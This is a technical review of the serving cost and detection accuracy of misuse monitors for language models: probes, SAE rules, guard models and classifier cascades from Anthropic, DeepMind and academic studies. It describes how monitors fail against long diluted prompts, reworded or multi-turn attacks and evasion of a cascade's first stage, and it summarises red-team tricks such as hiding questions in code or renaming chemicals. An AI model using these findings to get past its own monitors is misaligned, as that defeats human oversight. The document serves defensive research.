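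An added millisecond matters more if the user waits for it at every token than if the user waits for it once. The three unmonitored models that Yu and colleagues served at one request per second had median times to first token between 12 and 34 milliseconds, so a full millisecond would add 3% to 8%. A millisecond at every token would add about 14% to the 7.0 milliseconds that Llama-3.1-8B took per token. The probe that Sun and colleagues built adds its delay only once and reduces tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy, so it may well save more time than it takes. A probe that reads the end of a prompt to detect misuse would need much the same computation, although theirs is not a safety monitor.

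### Running many monitors together

A developer would probably want separate monitors for biological weapons, cyberattacks, jailbreaks and several kinds of misbehaviour by the model. Blum and colleagues ran six of their methods at once on Llama-3.1-8B and report 9.7% lower throughput than with an unmodified server. Their token rates for the same experiment, 6,815 versus 7,435 per second, imply a loss of 8.3%. Either way, throughput falls by roughly 1.5% for each method added.

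They also switched the methods off one by one while the server was running. Each switch takes microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM without a method took 28 seconds on this model and interrupted every conversation. With all six off, throughput returned to normal. An operator could therefore keep a compute-intensive monitor loaded and turn it on only during an attack, provided something that uses less compute is running to detect the attack.

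Spanioli and David ran 1,000 monitors at once. Their GateWatch rules combine a few SAE features with simple logic. For example, a rule might flag a prompt if either of two features has been active anywhere in it and a third is inactive at the last token. As each layer runs, the server computes only the features that the rules need, each just once even if many rules share it. It stores a single bit for each feature to record whether it was active. After the last layer, it looks up each rule's answer in a small table.

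The table below compares 1,000 of these rules with 1,000 monitors of other kinds on Gemma-2-9B, using one A100. All of them read every layer and the whole prompt. The figures for KV-cache capacity and throughput are percentages of the unmonitored server's. The last column gives the increase in the 99th-percentile time per output token at eight requests per second, about 70% of the unmonitored server's maximum.

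| 1,000 monitors of one kind | Weights | Stored state per request | KV-cache capacity | Throughput | Increase in slowest token times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GateWatch rules | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 99.8% | 97.1% | 5.5% |
| Linear probes, applied layer by layer | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 99.3% | 95.8% | 8.4% |
| Small neural networks | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 68.5% | 81.3% | 23.7% |
| Classifiers on selected SAE features | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB | 72.2% | 66.1% | 95.5% |

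The linear probes do almost as well as the GateWatch rules. The small neural networks need far more memory, partly because their scores cannot simply be averaged, so the server has to keep an average activation vector for every layer until the prompt ends. The SAE classifiers use about 265 features each, and the server must store the highest value that each feature has reached. With these classifiers, throughput falls by a third, but the slowest tokens take almost twice as long, so a developer who tested only throughput would underestimate the slowdown that users notice.

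The losses in the first two rows are much larger than the added arithmetic would suggest. A thousand linear probes on every layer of this model add about 1.7% to its FLOPs but reduced throughput by 4.2%. The GateWatch rules add only about 0.16% and still reduced throughput by 2.9%. Even 1,000 linear probes that read one layer at the last token, where the arithmetic is trivial, reduced it by between 1.5% and 1.9%. Starting extra operations and handling their results evidently takes time too. Below a certain size, making a probe smaller saves almost nothing, and a developer would gain more from better software. Spanioli and David ran the throughput test only twice per configuration, though, so differences of half a percentage point may not mean much.

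### What GateWatch gives up in accuracy

GateWatch saves little compared with linear probes, so its main advantage is that people can read its rules. Spanioli and David tested the rules' accuracy on 24 classification tasks, including spam, sentiment, grammar and paraphrase. They were right 80.5% of the time, against 81.7% for a classifier that used all 16,384 SAE features of one layer. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 points worse to 1.3 points better.

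That comparison favours the rules because they could use all 42 layers and every token, while the SAE classifier used only the last token at layer 20. When the rules had the same restricted input, their accuracy fell to 74.0%, 7.6 points below the SAE classifier's. A linear probe (plain logistic regression on the activations) reached 83.8% with the restricted input, the highest of the three, and was among the cheapest to serve.

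The rules beat the SAE classifier by 2.6 points on tasks that depend on which concepts appear in the text, such as spam detection, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks that depend on how statements relate, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much misuse detection is probably of the second kind, because whether a question about a pathogen is dangerous can depend on the surrounding text. None of the 24 tasks covers weapons or cyberattacks, and the one on toxic language has only 99 test examples. Reading a rule also depends on machine-written descriptions of the features, which Spanioli and David warn are sometimes vague or wrong.

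### Full sparse autoencoders

Making every SAE feature available, rather than a selection, slows serving a good deal more. Blum and colleagues found that a full SAE on one layer raised mean ITL by 2.6% to 9.1%, depending on the model. SAEs on five layers raised it by 13.5% to 42.8% and reduced throughput by up to 29.9%.

They separated the effects of computation and memory on Llama-3.1-70B, running on four A100s with five SAEs. The SAEs took up 11.5 GB on each accelerator, and prompts and answers of about 6,000 tokens each made memory for the KV cache scarce. Turning off the SAEs' computation while leaving their weights in place raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Giving the memory back to the KV cache raised it by a further 20%, because the server could then handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35. On a server with long conversations, the memory that SAEs occupy can therefore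 reduce throughput more than their computation does, as the estimates for Gemma 3 27B suggested.

Separate guard models, like those in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, have the same drawback, because their weights take up memory even when traffic is light.

### From these tests to a commercial fleet

Companies split their largest models over many accelerators. Two of the teams tested monitors under tensor parallelism, a form of splitting that divides the matrices within each layer among several accelerators. Blum and colleagues used it in all their tests of single methods, including the eight-accelerator runs of the 123-billion-parameter model, and the methods' relative overheads were similar from model to model. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B on one, two and four accelerators, and exporting activations added 1.7% to 3.3% overhead. Going from one accelerator to four made the model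 2.22 times as fast with monitoring and 2.25 times as fast without it, so monitoring hardly reduced the gain from splitting. Spanioli and David used only one accelerator.

Very large models often need to be split in other ways too. Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different accelerators, and expert parallelism does the same with the separate blocks of a mixture-of-experts model. Yu and colleagues designed their library to label each piece of data with its origin so that an analyst can reassemble it, but they report speed only for tensor parallelism. A probe that adds up scores from every layer would have to pass its running total along the pipeline. The total is very little data, but the monitor's software would have to coordinate with the server's.

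The tests also give some evidence on whether monitors disturb the optimisations that make serving fast. All three systems keep the recorded decode step intact, which removes the largest penalty. Blum and colleagues checked that methods that only read activations left the model's output identical, token for token. Spanioli and David compared their rules' decisions inside vLLM with those of a slower reference program and found that 14 of 7,014 differed, which they attribute to rounding. However, Blum and colleagues write that if a monitor forces the server to split merged operations, ORIGAMI leaves them split even when the monitor is off.

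Prefix caching is harder to accommodate, because it leaves a monitor no activations to read for the cached part of a prompt. ORIGAMI cannot apply different monitors to requests that share a cached prefix, and the GateWatch throughput tests ran without prefix caching. A service whose customers all share a long system prompt saves a lot of computation by caching it, so a monitor that required the server to process that prompt again would add far more overhead than any of the percentages above.

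None of the three systems papers reports a test with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The large model computes activations for all the drafted tokens, including those it then rejects. A monitor that keeps a running score would have to subtract the rejected tokens' contribution, or it might block an answer because of words the user would never have seen.

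A monitor probably slows a larger model by a smaller percentage. The fixed time needed to start the monitor's operations should be a smaller share of a longer step, and a linear probe's arithmetic grows more slowly than the model's. Faster serving has the opposite effect, because the same delay is a larger share of a shorter step. A company that has spent years speeding up its servers might therefore see a larger percentage slowdown than these teams measured, even if its monitor takes no more time.

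## How much detection is lost when monitors are made cheaper

A small monitor barely slows a server, but a developer also needs to know how many attacks it would miss that a more expensive monitor would catch. On easy tasks, the loss in accuracy can be small. The rules that Spanioli and David built were nearly as accurate as classifiers using every SAE feature, and used 99.98% less memory. Detecting misuse is harder. In the experiments described here, the best probes came fairly close to language-model classifiers overall, but missed considerably more attacks when someone had reworded a request or spread it over several turns.

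### Reusing the served model's computation

Current work on cheap misuse monitors owes much to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They looked for cheaper ways to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They estimated that screening prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the cost of serving by about 25%. Much of this screening repeats computation the served model already does, so they tried two ways of reusing that model's activations. One was a linear probe, and the other was a copy of the model's final layer or layers, retrained as a classifier that shares all the earlier layers with the served model.

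They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that human testers had used successfully against Claude. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers that needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as many FLOPs as the served model. They scored every method on the share of attacks it caught at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a classifier that works only at higher false-alarm rates is of little use on real traffic.

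Retraining a single layer slightly beat the 25% classifier, and retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. Anthropic keeps the model's dimensions confidential, so the estimate that the extra layer used 4.25% of the served model's FLOPs is illustrative. The linear probes did worse, and their results depended on how they combined information from different tokens. A probe that averaged the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier. One that took the highest moving average of its scores performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers and used an illustrative 0.1% of the served model's FLOPs. On this test, a developer could replace the 25% classifier with one retrained layer without losing detection, but would lose some by replacing it with a probe.

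Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that the human testers had attacked other Claude models, without knowing about the new detectors. Someone who could try prompts against a probe directly might find it easier to evade than a separate classifier, partly because the probe sits inside the model under attack. A cascade has a further weakness, because a prompt that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. The researchers therefore call for adaptive testing, in which attackers target the specific defence, before anyone deploys these methods. They also note that more training data would have improved the small separate classifiers, so the advantage of reusing activations may be smaller than the study found.

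### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published a much more detailed test. They built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because programmers and security staff make harmless requests that look very similar. The study covers only prompts, not the model's answers.

The researchers trained most of their probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, and tested them on data that differed in several ways. For example, the ordinary traffic in the training set came from one Google product, while the test traffic came from another and consisted entirely of coding requests. Four of the nine test groups contained harmless prompts: short ordinary requests, long ordinary requests, short questions about security and longer conversations about security. The other five contained attacks: short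 ones, long ones, conversations that gradually turned malicious, known jailbreaks and requests that another model had reworded to hide their purpose. The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code from public repositories.

Each probe read one layer, halfway through the model. The team trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. The designs differ mainly in how they combine tokens:

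- The mean linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt.
- The moving-average linear probe follows the Anthropic design and takes the highest value of a running average.
- The attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token in the average.
- MultiMax has several scoring heads, and each keeps only its highest-scoring token.
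- The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. The team selected this one for further experiments.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at variants of MultiMax.

To rank the monitors, the researchers combined their errors into one number. If F is the average false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, M the average share of attacks missed and H the average false-alarm rate on harmless security requests, then the published figures match

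error = (50F + 5M + 2H) / 57.

The team chose each probe's alarm threshold by minimising this error on the validation set. The table gives the weighted error on the test set. It also gives an average for each kind of mistake, with every test group counted equally.

| Monitor | Weighted error | False alarms, ordinary traffic | False alarms, harmless security requests | Attacks missed, all groups | Attacks missed, long prompts |
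|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.5% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 9.9% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 0.9% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 0.9% | 6.0% | 17.1% | 4.8% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 2.64% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16.5% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
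| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.5% | 20.1% | 29.3% | 55.4% |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 0.8% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 99.1% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 8.63% | 7.3% | 46.1% | 7.1% | 1.7% |

The selected probe costs almost nothing compared with using Flash as a classifier, but its weighted error is about 30% higher. It misses 16.5% of attacks, compared with 11.5% for Flash, and raises twice as many false alarms on ordinary traffic, but it flags far fewer harmless security requests. The probe also performs clearly better than Flash Lite, the cheapest language model in the comparison.

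Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits their results better than their other claim, that one version of the rolling probe, scored in the MultiMax way, outperforms all the language models. In their table, that probe's error is 2.50%, higher than those of Flash and Pro. Small differences between the leading monitors probably mean little. The top three probe designs trained on short prompts were statistically indistinguishable, and the error rates on harmless security conversations move in steps of 1.64 points, which implies only 61 test conversations.

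### Why long prompts defeat simple probes

The mean linear probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts because averaging dilutes them. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so nearly all of the average comes from harmless code. An attention probe can in principle give the harmful tokens more weight, but after training on short prompts it still missed 88%.

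Taking the highest-scoring token avoids dilution but causes false positives, because among nearly a million tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance. One version of MultiMax missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The moving-average probe, which had done well in Anthropic's test, flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless security conversations. Its weighted error was higher than the plain average's.

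As a compromise, the rolling attention probe raises an alarm only when several tokens close together score high, and code elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute the result. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, although its training set contained no long prompts. The fix adds almost nothing to the running cost, because the server can update the probe's result after each token and needs to store only the scores in the current window and the highest result so far.

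Training an attention probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower weighted error, 2.38%, but raised the training cost 22-fold. The activations for million-token prompts do not fit in accelerator memory, so the training program has to keep moving them in and out. A large service could presumably afford this, but it is a bigger obstacle for researchers, who may want to compare thousands of designs.

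Monitors that read text also have trouble with long prompts. Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks in the Gemini study. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short unsafe passages inside harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard models, counting strict and lenient settings separately. The models caught 76% of the unsafe texts at about 250 words but only 25% at about 32,000. When the researchers filled the whole length with copies of the unsafe passage, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution accounts for most of the loss. Checking the text in chunks recovered part of that loss. Replacing a probe with a small guard model would therefore not necessarily improve detection on long prompts.

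### Reworded requests

The selected Gemini probe missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. But the probe missed 42% of the requests that a model had reworded, compared with 21% for Flash, and 26% of the attacks spread over a conversation, compared with 14%. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Someone who keeps rephrasing a request is therefore likely to get past the probe sooner than past Flash, though neither reliably stops such a person.

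Good scores on standard benchmarks can hide this weakness. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that probes reading only the last token of a prompt caught 96% to 100% of the requests in two widely used sets of harmful prompts. On a third set, the same probes caught most plain requests but missed many after the researchers wrapped them in jailbreak text. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of these, but the probes were already flagging harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and would then flag more.

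A probe may also detect little that an even simpler monitor would miss. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading activations on 15 open models, using prompts reworded in various ways. One of the 38 was Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. On every model, a classifier based on word frequencies separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the original Latent Guard did when it read activations at the end of the user's instruction. Other probes read at that point did about as well as small text classifiers trained on the same examples. Text classifiers like these cost very little to run and need no access to the serving software.

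Reading the activations just before the model begins its answer worked better. The monitor then caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. However, the monitor's score largely tracked whether the model was going to refuse, and part of its lead came from polite or partial refusals that the researchers' word search had counted as compliance. Such a monitor is likely to be least useful when a jailbreak has gotten the model to comply, which is when a developer needs it most. The models had at most 32 billion parameters. The original Latent Guard recipe uses only 200 training prompts, so a company with more data may well get better results.

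Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether a monitor has to read the original activations. They trained monitors to predict whether a hint from the user, or an instruction hidden in a tool's output, had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read activations from the original computation, and others read activations from a fresh run of the same model on text that the researchers had reformatted, paraphrased or placed after a new system prompt. On the hint task, monitors that read the original computation had an area under the curve (AUROC) between 0.96 and 0.98. Across both tasks, the best alternative was never more than 0.014 lower. Replaying the exact text gave nearly the same result as reading the original activations.

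A developer who stored only text and reran the model on it would thus lose little detection. However, the original computation helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour, and these cases may include some that investigators care about most.

### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A cascade can recover some of the detection that a probe loses. When Kramár and colleagues had the selected probe defer some cases to Flash, the error was lowest with about 8% of cases deferred, and was below that of either monitor alone. Deferring more cases raised the error, because the probe was right about some of the cases that Flash got wrong. Sending a random 8% to Flash would reduce the probe's weighted error only from 2.64% to about 2.59%, so almost all of the gain comes from choosing the right cases to defer.

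The cascade that cost a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error rate. By the cascade formula, that cost corresponds to deferring about 2% of cases, while deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash. The two figures probably describe different points on the same curve, but the exact deferral rate is unclear because an appendix gives the share deferred at the lowest-error point as about 3%.

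The error bars are wide, and most of the cascades' error bars overlap with one another and with Flash's. The researchers also varied the thresholds on the test data, which may have made the results look slightly better. The evidence that a cascade can match Flash at a small fraction of the cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that one can beat it. A stronger second stage did not help, since Flash gave better results than Pro at every cost, even when Pro's reasoning tokens were counted as free.

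Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found similar results at Anthropic. Using either a moving-average probe or a single retrained layer as the first stage, and their largest retrained model as the second, cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. Some of these two-stage monitors slightly outperformed the large model alone. The researchers attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes, and warn that the advantage might not survive attackers who learn to evade the first stage.

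### What a false alarm is worth

The weights of 50, 5 and 2 in the Gemini study reflect how serious the researchers considered each kind of mistake. Because attacks are rare, they wanted almost no alarms on ordinary traffic, but they accepted occasional alarms on harmless security requests. With these weights, reducing false alarms on ordinary traffic by a tenth of a percentage point counts as much as catching another 1% of attacks.

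In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. The researchers raised the weight because the lower one produced thresholds that let too many attacks through. They published both sets of results, which show how much detection can be lost when the false-alarm rate is lowered. With the earlier weights, the selected design flagged 0.3% of ordinary traffic instead of 1.0%, but missed 29% of attacks instead of 17%. The weights also affect which monitor ranks best. Under the earlier weights, two probes beat every language model, and a plain attention probe came third even though it missed 92% of attacks in long prompts. A developer with different priorities could rank the same monitors differently.

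How much a false alarm matters also depends on what it triggers. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. In a million requests, the selected probe, at its average error rates, would catch about 83 of the 100 attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 120 false alarms for every attack caught. If each alarm blocked an answer, 1% of ordinary requests would fail, which is 20 times the share of queries that Anthropic's shadow deployment flagged. If each alarm only triggered a classifier costing 15% as much as the served model, the false alarms would add about 0.15% to the cost of serving. The probe could therefore be a good first stage even if it is much too inaccurate to block answers on its own.

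### When false alarms exceed the budget

A developer can set a limit on the false-alarm rate, then choose the threshold that meets it on stored examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether such limits hold on new data. The hardest test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters malicious instructions in the output of its tools. Monitors with a 10% limit raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of harmless cases. The main activation monitor flagged 14 of the 75 harmless cases, which would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the new cases resembled the old ones. A monitor without access to activations did no better, at 20.0%.

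With a 5% budget, the same activation monitor raised no false alarms, but it caught only 2 of the 38 attacks. Another version had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught none. AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would raise far too many alarms, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch very few attacks at the threshold a developer would use.

On two other datasets the activation monitors stayed within the 10% budget, with false-alarm rates of 2.0% and 8.7%. A rate far below the budget is also a drawback, because a less strict threshold would have caught more. Gao used fairly small open models, and the AgentDojo test had slightly fewer attacks than the study's plan required, so these rates are a poor guide to what a frontier developer would see. But with any monitor, live traffic can differ from the examples used to set the threshold.

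Repeated checks make the budget harder to keep. If each check has a false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of raising an alarm. Checks on the same task are usually correlated, which lowers that chance, but a monitor that looks acceptable on single messages may still interrupt a large share of long agent tasks. The AgentDojo figures include this effect because Gao counted a case as a false alarm if any harmless attempt among ten tries at it raised an alarm.

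Setting a low limit on false alarms also requires many harmless examples. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below a share α, a developer needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α) independent harmless cases, which is 59 for a 5% limit. Gao had only 23 on a fourth dataset, so the procedure set no threshold there. A limit of 0.05% would require about 6,000 cases, which a large AI company could easily collect. However many cases it collects, later traffic may differ from them, so the developer would have to keep measuring false alarms in live use and adjust the threshold as traffic changes.

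## Anthropic's published costs from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of what it costs to monitor live traffic for misuse. Its monitors were external classifiers in January 2025, and by the summer of 2026 at least one apparently used a probe. Over that period, the reported overhead fell from 23.7% of the cost of serving the model to about 1%. The two percentages are for different served models, and probes account for only part of the fall.

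### The classifiers of January 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic aimed mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution. A language model generated training examples from it, and the team used them to fine-tune two external classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other scored the answer token by token and could stop it partway through.

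Anthropic built two versions of the system. The first used classifiers as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of red-teaming (paid attempts to break the system), 183 active testers found no universal jailbreak. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and Anthropic acknowledged that it also needed a lot of computation and might not be practical to deploy.

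For the later version, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the unguarded model. They calculated this overhead by applying estimated costs per input and output token to a random sample of Claude.ai queries, assuming efficient software that caches prompts. They did not measure it on a running server.

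The 0.38% refusal figure is the increase over the unguarded model's refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations, and Anthropic describes it as not statistically significant. The thresholds were also fairly lenient, allowing up to 0.5 percentage points of extra false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, a public set of chat logs, and up to 5% on single questions. Anthropic calibrated its later classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, so some of the later improvement in refusals may come simply from a stricter target.

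In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind, and 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight test questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had already paid testers $95,000 in the earlier programme. The 23.7% figure covers only computation, so it doesn't include these payments or the participants' time.

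### What Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block answers, at first only about biological weapons.

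Anthropic cites pre-production tests that showed "only moderate compute overhead", but gives no percentage. Three months earlier it had called a 23.7% overhead "moderate", so this one could well be a fifth or a quarter of the cost of serving the model.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that the deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the public test and had a lower target for false alarms. Anthropic warned that they might therefore be less robust. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from an earlier bounty programme, while the older system that had withstood the red-teaming blocked 93.1%. This comparison is biased towards the new classifiers, because the attacks were designed to get past an early version of the older system.

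Anthropic also ran more powerful classifiers offline, which it said can perform better because they do not face the same limits on latency and computation. Those limits evidently constrained what it was willing to run live. The real-time classifiers were language models that read text. Anthropic mentioned classifiers that read the model's internals only as a possible addition, alongside text classifiers that used more computation, if jailbreaks became too easy.

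Sharma and colleagues presented the overhead and the refusal rate as evidence that the system was viable, but Cunningham and colleagues later blamed both for limiting deployment. Each paper had a reason for its emphasis, since the first introduced the method and the second a cheaper replacement.

Anthropic's actions in the meantime are better evidence. Within four months, it deployed a closely related system on its most capable model. This system covered a narrow subject and had a stricter limit on false alarms. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold for these protections. The cost therefore did not prevent deployment where Anthropic thought the danger might be serious, though it may have discouraged wider use.

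### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The costs in the table are relative to the previous generation's. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Model guarded in red-teaming | Relative cost | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries |
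|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The previous generation used Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts and a smaller model to screen answers. It is probably the system Anthropic launched with Opus 4, or a close variant. Both systems paired an input classifier with an output classifier, and testers attacked both on Claude Sonnet 3.7 before Opus 4 launched.

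Attackers exploited the fact that the two classifiers worked separately. They scattered a harmful question through a block of harmless code and had the model reassemble it, or told the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. An answer written that way looks harmless to a classifier that has not read the prompt. Anthropic switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. This cost 50% more, because Haiku now also read the answers. Vulnerabilities per query fell by more than half, and refusals by about half.

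The two-stage cascade reduced the cost again. Anthropic switched to a newer second-stage classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and put a model about a third of its size in front of it. The smaller model accounts for 77% of the cost under the cascade formula.

The totals fit the formula less well. Cunningham and colleagues write that the new second-stage classifier alone cut the cost threefold, which would put it at 50 on the table's scale. The formula puts the whole cascade at 0.433 of that, or about 22, but they report 27.8. For the formula to give 27.8, the second stage would have to cost about 64, only 2.3 times less than the old exchange classifier. Rounding and costs that the simple formula leaves out may each explain some of the gap.

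The last system replaces the small first-stage model with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and keeps a Haiku 4.5 classifier as the second stage. The final decision combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

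A probe is useful in the final decision because it makes different mistakes from a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested one on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the guarded model. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It did better than the small first-stage model and nearly as well as Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging its score with Haiku's stopped more attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, because their errors were more alike.

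The system with the probe had a lower vulnerability rate in red-teaming than the cascade without one, but the difference is too small to show that the probe made the system more robust. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe over about 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, the expected number of vulnerabilities is 1.7. At the previous generation's rate it is about 3.7, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts on the three systems that used them, less than half the previous generation's rate.

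Even that comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the bounties and replaced four of the eight questions partway through. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### How much of the saving came from probes

The cost fell about 43-fold from the exchange classifier to the system with the probe. A newer model and better software account for a factor of 2.3 to 3, depending on which of the published figures is right. Adding the small first-stage model accounts for another factor of 1.8 to 2.3, and switching to a probe accounts for the remaining factor of 7.9.

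Most of that last factor comes from no longer running a language model on all traffic. If the probe had escalated 10% of traffic, as the small model did, the cost would have fallen from 27.8 to about 6.4. The probe's actual escalation rate of 5.5% reduced it further, to 3.5. A more accurate first stage may explain the lower rate, but the served model, the traffic and the threshold also changed.

On the table's scale, the newer model and software saved between 86 and 100 points. The probe saved about 24, because Anthropic added it last, when there was less left to save. If Anthropic had added the probe first, and it had escalated the same 5.5% of traffic to the old exchange classifier, the cost would have dropped from 150 to about 8. A developer with an older classifier could therefore get most of the saving from a probe alone, if the probe were accurate enough to keep escalations that low.

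The saving was also smaller on real traffic than on stored red-teaming data. On the red-teaming data, Cunningham and colleagues report that a cascade with a probe was more robust than Haiku 4.5 alone and cost 100 times less, which implies that about 1% of exchanges went to the second stage. In the shadow deployment, the cascade escalated 5.5% of exchanges, which makes it about 18 times cheaper than running Haiku 4.5 on everything. The threshold may have been more cautious there, but a developer who budgeted from the red-teaming data would still have needed about five times as much second-stage capacity as planned.

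### From a relative cost to a share of serving cost

Taking 3.5% of the 2025 overhead of 23.7% gives about 0.8% of the cost of serving, but this estimate is shaky because it mixes two older systems. The 2025 system used Haiku to read both prompts and answers, so its cost was probably closer to the exchange classifier's, at 150. If the two costs were equal, the overhead would be 23.7% × 3.5 / 150, or about 0.55%.

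In the post announcing the paper, Anthropic's own figure is roughly 1% extra compute "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". That is close to both estimates, given the rounding. But it is a projection for Opus 4.0, and the shadow deployment used Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 cost a third as much per token to run as Opus 4.0, for example, the overhead would be about 3%.

The 1% figure also gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's overhead in 2025. If 3.5% of the previous generation's cost equals 1% of the cost of serving Opus 4, the previous generation's overhead was about 29%. "Roughly 1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the overhead between 14% and 43%. The middle of that range fits the "moderate" overhead of May 2025. If it was 29%, the exchange classifier would have added about 43% and the cascade without a probe about 8%.

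Cunningham and colleagues write that the refusal rates come from the first week after each system was deployed to production traffic. If "deployed" means full deployment, Anthropic may have run a monitor with about 43% overhead on Opus 4 for at least a week. It could also mean shadow deployment, as it did for the system with the probe, or deployment on part of the traffic.

All these costs are Anthropic's own estimates. The UK and US government AI institutes and the non-profit FAR.AI red-teamed versions of the system, which tested its robustness to some extent, but the paper describes no similar outside check on the costs. Anthropic also chose the comparison in its post, which describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop. That is correct relative to the 0.38% rate of 2025, but the drop is about a third relative to the previous generation in the table, and the cascade without a probe refused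 fewer queries than the system with one.

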